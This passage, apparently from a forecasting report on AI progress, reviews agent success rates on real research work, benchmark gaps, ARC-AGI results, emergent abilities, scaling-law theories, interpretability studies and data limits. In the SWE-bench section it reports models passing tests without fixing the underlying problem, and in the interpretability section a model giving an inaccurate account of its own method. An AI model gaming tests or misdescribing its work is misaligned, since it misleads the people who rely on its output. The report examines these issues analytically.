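| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running models for users) | 25% |

Code is at the bottom of this table, though we would expect it near the top if models were good only at what a program can check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories: communication again did best, at 69%, ahead of analysis at 58% and building research infrastructure at 43%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a colleague may accept an adequate message, whereas serving code has to work inside a very large system. Difficulty and the amount of context a task needs seem to matter at least as much as whether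 a program can check the answer.

OpenAI's method favours tasks with a clear outcome. In its first report of this kind, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company said an AI agent classified each piece of work as a success or failure, and the company left out work with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

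The September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern, including for some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition of an intern requires only that the system work under human direction, so the later figures are compatible with the claim, even though agents working alone still failed most tasks in the two-to-four-hour range.

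Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, increasing monitoring from a tenth to four-tenths of their work would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, which could lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement.

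### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Ramez Naam uses the same data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He estimates that the models' benchmark scores imply the same success rate on tasks of about nine hours (33 times the OpenAI figure) and six hours (41 times the Google figure).

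Naam's adjustment is generous to the models. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks from researchers and for faulty tools. Such allowances matter a lot when the threshold is 80% success. If 15% of requests are bound to fail whatever the model does, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as shallow as METR's, that can make the time horizon look several times shorter. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

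Part of the gap may come from METR's human completion times, which could be up to ten times too long for people who already know the project. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would leave a gap of a little over threefold at OpenAI. The nine-hour figure is also extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's own 80% figure for Mythos Preview was about four hours.

Task selection could widen or narrow the gap. Benchmarks leave out jobs that a program can't score, which makes models look better. Researchers probably avoid giving agents work they expect to go badly, which makes the agents' record at OpenAI look better too. But researchers also give agents less detail than a benchmark would. Lee notes that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

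A difference in current performance matters less for forecasts than a difference in the rate of improvement. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest benchmark results, it would trail benchmark performance by 18 months, or by about six months with the tenfold allowance for human time. If it improves more slowly, the lag will keep growing. Naam believes this is happening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts he examined had implied.

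As a rough check, the table below shows the results of fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two headline success rates for March and two for October, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths.

| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than on benchmarks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This supports Naam on reliable work, but not the broader claim that practical ability is growing much more slowly than benchmarks suggest. The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they lie far below the task lengths used for the fit. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes rather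 than 16. The data also cover only seven months, during which the mix of delegated tasks may have changed.

### Passing a test and doing the job

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR directly tested how well an automatic check identifies good work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, which counts a change as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

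Many of the changes the reviewers rejected had failed to fix the underlying problem, not just fallen short on style, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. A model trained to pass tests can learn to do so without producing what the person who wrote them wanted, so even code, the best example of a verifiable task, was only partly verifiable here.

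METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit, because the agents couldn't revise their work in response to comments as a human developer would. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. A summary on daily.dev mentions weaker evidence that quality as judged by the maintainers was improving more slowly than benchmark scores. If that holds for newer agents, it would support Naam's view that the gap is growing.

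Results on the Remote Labor Index suggest the opposite. The benchmark gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as product design, architecture and video animation, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

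This is the best evidence that the gains reach beyond mathematics and code, since no program can decide whether an animation is good enough for a client. A model that had mastered only automatically checked tasks should have stayed near its starting score. Still, Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on most projects. Freelance projects also come with a brief, a set of files and a clear end, whereas an employee often has to work out what the project should be.

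### Unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles are the first two versions of his test, now called ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the solver in a simple game without instructions or a stated goal. People could solve all 135 of its environments without having seen them before, but every leading model scored below 1% at first, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

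The new version scores efficiency as well as success. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. An agent that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%. The human in the formula is the second-best of ten first-time players, so an average person would score less than 100%.

Scores rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results as of 4 December. The human figures below are for panels, so they show that people could solve the puzzles, but not that a typical person could solve them all.

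| Test | People | Best AI results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | 91.25% (Fields Model, a competition entry), 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 100% | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, with the provider's own set-up | 100% | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 97.5% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. The provider's set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Chollet accepts general features like these if every customer can use them and the tester reports the settings and cost, but he rules out software built for the benchmark (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Such software can produce very misleading scores. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus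 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state. So a language model can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and predict the effects of its actions, at least when the environment is small and abstract. LeCun had said that language models cannot predict such effects. The result may lend some support to Marcus's position, because the model succeeded by writing down symbols and rules, although nobody had programmed them in.

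It is harder to say whether the models are now good at learning new things or have become practised at this kind of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. That beat the 24.03% that won the previous year's competition, though hardly anyone would call such a small model generally intelligent.

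### New ideas

In one test, AI agents barely sped up the training of a small language model, even though a clock measures the result, which suggests that models need more than automatic checking. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. METR gave several models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

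METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% improvement, and that their total effort was worth about $250,000. Agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of $3,300 at best. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but found most of them unoriginal. METR's interviews suggest why this work is hard. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and knowing which idea to try next is a skill that can't be learned directly from timing results. But METR tested none of the models released since mid-2026, which are far better at exploring unfamiliar problems.

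OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of labour. They credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, so an agent can be very valuable without supplying the main idea.

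ARC Prize is working on a fourth version of its test for early 2027. The new version will require solvers to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

### Robots and the dinner table

LeCun's test is whether a robot can do household chores. In his 2024 lecture at Harvard, he pointed out that any ten-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in minutes, and that no machine could. The task needs no advanced knowledge, but every kitchen is different, and a robot can't practice the same grip thousands of times on dishes that break.

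Language models have started to control robots, though mostly in easier conditions. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is surprisingly high, since LeCun would expect such a model to know almost nothing about physical movement. But mistakes in a simulator do no physical damage, and a robot that failed in about four of every ten attempts would be too unreliable to use in a home.

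Specialised systems do better on real machines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A production line brings similar parts to the same place all day. Neither result shows that a robot can pass LeCun's test of walking into a house for the first time and starting on the dishes, as a ten-year-old can.

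## What follows from deep learning being poorly understood

Developers had no theory of deep learning that predicted their models would solve open problems in mathematics before they could reliably clear a dinner table. They found out by training and testing the models. Sceptics of scaling argue that a trend nobody can explain may break at any time, while advocates reply that, without a theory, nobody can say where it will stop.

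### What "black box" means

Developers can look inside their neural networks, even though the networks are often called black boxes. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's parameters secret from outsiders, but its own staff can inspect them, and doing so helps much less than one might expect. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every parameter, intermediate result and adjustment during training, and that the rule for making the adjustments fits on one line. The paper describes the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity. Similarly, a biologist can read an animal's complete genome but can't work out from it how the animal will behave.

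Nobody can explain most of a large model's behaviour from its parameters, or derive what a planned model will be able to do from its design, data and compute. The second limitation matters more for forecasting because forecasters have to extrapolate from earlier models instead, which works much better for loss than for abilities.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores stayed close to zero until models reached 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA, then rose sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far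 better.

Some techniques also worked only in large models. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters did no better when asked for a chain of thought than when asked for the answer alone. A developer who had tried the technique only on small models would have concluded that it was useless.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps result from the scoring. The argument uses the same arithmetic as LeCun's formula for compounding errors. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with a probability of about p^L. The table applies this to a ten-token answer, with per-token accuracy rising by the same amount from each row to the next.

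| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers that are entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers hardly changes at first and then jumps from 11% to 60%. A small test makes the jump look even more abrupt. A model that gets 0.1% of answers entirely right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it appears to lack the ability.

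Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% appeared under just two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss.

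This explains a lot of the apparent jumps, but they still matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models whose accuracy was flat, but they added that this did not let anyone predict the model size at which accuracy would rise. The formula p^L would predict that size if p were known for larger models, but p is hard to define for a task such as finding a proof, which has no single correct string of tokens.

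Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two sets of exam questions by accuracy and by the probability they gave to the correct choice. Both measures began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes that appeared together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues had written that their argument did not rule out emergent abilities in general.

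Far larger models have been just as hard to predict. In a post for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" at which losses their new abilities would appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky said in a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

Loss is still useful once a model's abilities have been measured. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. A developer who matches an earlier model's loss more cheaply can therefore expect to match its abilities too. But the developer can't use this relationship to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss lower than any model has reached.

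### Forecasting a test score from small models

Developers want to know how a large model will score on a particular test before they pay to train it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, followed no trend or were too noisy to use.

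Small changes in the set-up could alter the result. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better. Some of the irregularity came from weak experiments. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to follow no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but a trend appeared in a study with a wider range of losses. So the 39% figure describes a particular set of experiments and is a poor estimate of how many abilities are predictable in principle.

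A few months later, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by predicting scores directly from compute. The team, at Apple, used the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy after a correction for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. Suppose that ten times the compute halves the left-hand side. Halving the logarithm is the same as taking the square root of Q, so successive tenfold increases would raise accuracy from 10% to 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. The score climbs quickly through the middle of the range and then levels off, without any change in the underlying rule.

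Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted scores on 12 tests for runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. The average error was two percentage points, though it was nearly six on a set of mathematics word problems. These predictions are accurate enough to help plan a model. But compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so a 6.7-fold increase takes only about 14 months. The team also used only runs that already scored at least five points above chance, so the formula can predict how an ability grows once it is visible, but not whether a new one will appear.

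Post-training is a further complication because it can greatly raise a model's scores without changing its pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores that developers could realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining. They collected results for about 7,000 model versions and drew a curve just below the very best scores. They then checked whether models from the next few months stayed under the curve as often as expected.

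On four of the six tests, the share that did so was within two percentage points of the target. On competition mathematics, new models kept scoring above the curve. Forecasts based on compute alone were too low in this field, where developers were finding better methods, so the error favoured the optimists.

Some failed forecasts may come from poor experiments rather than unpredictable models. Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. The 2026 study by Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried to find a scaling law using models of only 4 million to 34 million parameters. No law was visible when the team tried 4 combinations of settings at each size. The law was clear but imprecise with 64 combinations, and became accurate only with 256. Smaller models were more sensitive to these settings.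 About 8% of random combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Better tuning would therefore make experiments on small models more informative, though the team warns that slight errors still compound when researchers extrapolate the loss.

Even a run that has already started is hard to forecast. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and used language models and statistical programs to predict the rest of each run from its first 20%. The language models were also given the settings, a description and some of the code. A score of 0 meant doing no better than repeating the last value, and 1 meant a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, barely ahead of the 0.62 scored by a curve-fitting program that was given only the start of each run.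 On the noisy rewards of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

The best language models did have some useful knowledge of training. Zhao and colleagues showed the models part of each training run and described changes to the code that would take effect only later. Two models correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs of runs. This is the practical knowledge of an experienced engineer, who can often tell what a change will do without being able to derive it.

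### Why loss might follow a power law

A theory that explained the scaling laws might also let researchers predict when they will stop holding. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic that such a theory is coming, admit that the field still doesn't know why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, trace the law to the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Imagine approximating a hilly landscape with flat, tilted tiles. Halving the width of the tiles takes four times as many on a two-dimensional map, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The height error at each point falls with the square of the width, and the loss falls with the square of that error. If the number of tiles grows with the number of parameters, N,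 the loss falls as

1 / N^(4/d)

so data with more dimensions give slower returns.

This would explain why the trend lasts so long. In a space with dozens of dimensions, a modest increase in resolution takes far more parameters, so the loss can keep falling slowly as models grow by many orders of magnitude. The theory did well on artificial data whose dimension the researchers controlled. For language, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside GPT-type models. With 90 dimensions, the formula gives a 3% cut in loss for each doubling of parameters, instead of the 5% that Kaplan and colleagues found. This gap is still consistent with the theory, which treats 4/d as the minimum exponent, but predicting only a minimum makes the theory a weak guide to the actual rate.

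*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) develops the idea further and identifies other conditions under which the exponent doesn't depend on the data. The theory may also fit text poorly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) objects that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious smooth surface to divide up, and instead studies scaling on random walks through networks of points.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the diminishing returns from scaling to how often each skill is useful. The theory assumes that predicting text takes a huge number of separate facts and skills, that a model either has each one or doesn't, and that it learns the most common first. Each new skill helps less than the one before because it comes up less often. If the k-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after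 a model has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to 1/n^α. With α at 0.083, the value measured on a family of open models called Pythia, doubling the number of skills removes about 6% of that loss.

One theory is that models learn each skill suddenly but different skills at different points, so their average loss falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. The pattern was less clear in real language, where the Pythia models improved on most tokens at several sizes rather than in a single jump. The researchers suggest that several skills contribute to one prediction. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because gradual improvement would then fit it too.

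The theory makes a sharper prediction about data, which can be tested against the Chinchilla formula. The exponent for data should equal α/(α + 1), where α is the exponent for parameters. The original parameter exponent of 0.34 gives a predicted data exponent of 0.25, not far from the published 0.28. The corrected parameter exponent of 0.348 gives 0.26, but the corrected data exponent is 0.366. A fairly good match therefore became a bad one after the revision, which also changed how much improvement seemed to be left.

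*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds, more generally, that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with the number of training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, gives equal exponents for parameters and training steps, which is closer to published results. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, and treats the skill-frequency theory as a special case of a broader model.

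The theory may be useful even if it is only partly right. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to work out how much a larger model helps when text is scarce. Training on the same text again adds no new examples of rare skills, so the gain from more parameters depends on how much distinct text is available.

A third group of theories puts the cause inside the network. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) starts from the observation that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another, but less so in a wider network, so doubling the width roughly halves the part of the loss caused by interference. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) adds depth and training time, and proposes fixed exponents for width, depth and training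 time. These exponents agreed well with the Pythia models after the study excluded those with too little training.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that the predicted effect of width depends on how common each feature is, and that the supporting measurements come from the part of the model that turns its internal numbers into token probabilities. These measurements don't identify what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network.

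All of these theories were built to produce a falling line on a graph, so observing one doesn't show which theory is right. A better test is to predict the exponent from measurements of the data or the network before training anything. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings, though they cite *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) as progress. A theory that passed this test would still leave the abilities unexplained. Even if the skill-frequency theory were exactly right, predicting which skill comes next would require a list of skills in order of frequency, which nobody has.

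### What researchers have found inside models

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained model produces its answers. Their work is directly relevant to the disagreement between LeCun, who thinks text leaves out too much about the world, and Gwern, who thinks a model has to learn how the world works to predict well.

In the classic experiment, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small GPT-type model on lists of legal moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. The model learned to make legal moves almost perfectly. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and it was right for nearly every square. When they edited those numbers to represent a different position, the model chose moves that were legal in the new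 position. This showed that the model chose its moves partly by using its internal representation of the board.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied related methods to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to trace the steps that led to particular answers. Before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet, candidate words for the end of that line, such as "rabbit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line with a different ending. This is evidence that a system which produces one token at a time can plan ahead, at least over the length of a line.

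When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. That explanation was wrong, so researchers can't find out how a model works simply by asking it. Examining its internals is slow, and the researchers who traced this addition said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

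In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the orbits very accurately. They then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have done this easily, but this model's predictions implied a nonsensical law, which differed between sets of solar systems. The model had learned shortcuts for predicting orbits that were of little use for other tasks.

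The same study found that models trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because a probe can find the board in a model's internal numbers even if the model, when learning a new task, relies mainly on the information it needs to predict the next move. Prediction does produce knowledge of the world, but that knowledge may be only as deep as the training task requires.

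Gwern's argument holds only if harder prediction problems make a model learn more deeply. Orbits may have been too easy, since the model could predict them without learning about force. Text contains physics textbooks, programs and arguments about both, which are harder to predict with shortcuts. This is a reason to expect a different result from a large language model, but it doesn't replace testing one.

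Some newer findings go against Gary Marcus's view that networks lack rules. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research that found three-stage symbolic circuits inside language models, as well as neurons that work the same way across languages, none of which had been programmed in. Marcus could still say that a circuit that handles familiar puzzles may fail on strange ones, the subject of his 1998 experiment. Finding the circuit doesn't settle how far it generalises.

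By 2026, interpretability research had therefore undermined the most sweeping claims on both sides. Some models build internal representations of what they predict, so it is wrong to say that models only match surface patterns. But a model can predict accurately without representing things correctly, so a low loss doesn't prove that it understands.

### Broken trends and unknown ceilings

The sceptics are right that an unexplained trend can end without warning. A spring stretches in proportion to its load until the load is heavy enough to deform it permanently, and careful measurements with light loads don't reveal where that point is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local description of the experiments behind it, because the slope can differ under other conditions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that scaling laws lack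 the centuries of precise measurements that support physical laws.

But people used many physical laws successfully before anyone could explain them. Simon and colleagues' examples include Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases. The lack of a theory means that the trend could break next year, but is no reason to think that it probably will. A sceptic who predicts when it will break needs other evidence, such as a shortage of data or money.

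Advocates of scaling can point to limits that people declared too early. Wei and colleagues give the example of Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or its training on next-token prediction was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3 and about three times as many parameters, later beat chance.

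One mistaken claim about a ceiling doesn't show that there is none. Sharma and Kaplan give several ways a power law could end: the data could run out, only true randomness could be left to predict, or further progress could depend on fine details that only very large models can pick up. Larger models did worse on some of the tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined. People might be unable to name a ceiling even the day before progress stopped, so their inability to name one now doesn't mean that progress will continue.

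Our poor understanding of deep learning should therefore widen forecasts in both directions. OpenAI's losses have already surprised people both ways, staying flat for almost three years and then falling much more steeply than a standard scaling law would suggest. A simple calculation shows how the uncertainty grows. Suppose the part of the loss a model can still remove is proportional to 1/C^γ, where C is compute, and γ is probably 0.15 but could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.18.

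| Increase in compute | Share of removable loss left if γ = 0.18 | If γ = 0.15 | If γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| 100 times | 44% | 50% | 58% |
| 10,000 times | 19% | 25% | 33% |

The three forecasts are close together after a fivefold increase, which is about a year's growth, but after a 10,000-fold increase the slowest leaves about 1.7 times as much loss as the fastest. This gap assumes that the formula holds and only the exponent is uncertain. A change in methods or an unexpected limit could put the result outside the table's range.

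A forecast based on an empirical trend deserves the most trust when the trend averages over many examples, several teams have found it independently, and the forecast stays close to conditions they have already tested. Forecasts of the loss of a somewhat larger model, trained by the same method on the same kind of data, meet all three conditions. Forecasts of its score on a familiar test meet most of them, provided that smaller models already do better than chance. Forecasts of when a model will first show a new ability meet none of them, and people who ask when AI will match human intelligence are usually asking for this kind of forecast.

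## Whether data, computing power and money can keep growing

Even if the scaling laws keep holding, AI progress could slow because developers run short of text, chips, electricity or money. A leading training run costs about $500 million, and Epoch AI finds that the cost grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run would cost about $138 trillion in ten years, more than the world now produces in a year. Unless AI makes the world economy vastly larger, the cost has to stop growing this fast within a decade. People disagree about how soon that will happen and how much AI would still progress afterwards.

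### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since updated) estimates how much human-written text the public web contains. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of text on each. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's central estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

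They judged that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but developers can use the good text several times. After both adjustments, the stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held 10 trillion to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would match the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. This would happen about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, as many do.

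The amount of text a model needs also depends on its design. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their parts for each token. This saves compute but requires more training text. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, a very sparse model trained with 5 × 10^28 operations would ideally have 1,400 trillion tokens, compared with about 400 trillion for a conventional model trained with the same compute.

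Developers could look beyond the public web, but the alternatives are poor. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps hold enough private text to delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using it would seriously harm users' privacy. Paying ten million people to type full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

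### Using the same text again

Most early LLMs saw each piece of text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much repetition helps. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model trained once on 178 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

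D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the original |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition, because a model that sees the same text too often eventually gets worse at predicting new text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. But when they kept the text fixed and enlarged the model, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. It hardly changed when the amount of text grew along with the model. Leading developers are enlarging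 their models while the web barely grows, so they should expect less from repetition than the formula suggests. However, the experiments used models more than a hundred times smaller than the leading ones, so the exact number of passes may not apply to larger models.

Better training methods can get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens but as much compute as they could use. They penalised large parameter values up to 30 times as strongly as usual, which discourages memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that ordinary training would need about five times as much text to do as well. Under the Chinchilla rule, the need for text grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year at present. If the fivefold saving held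 for the largest models, it would cover about two years of that growth.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) improves on these methods but warns that the best results can take an impractical number of training steps. The steps have to run one after another, so buying more chips doesn't fully solve the problem.

### Training on text that models wrote

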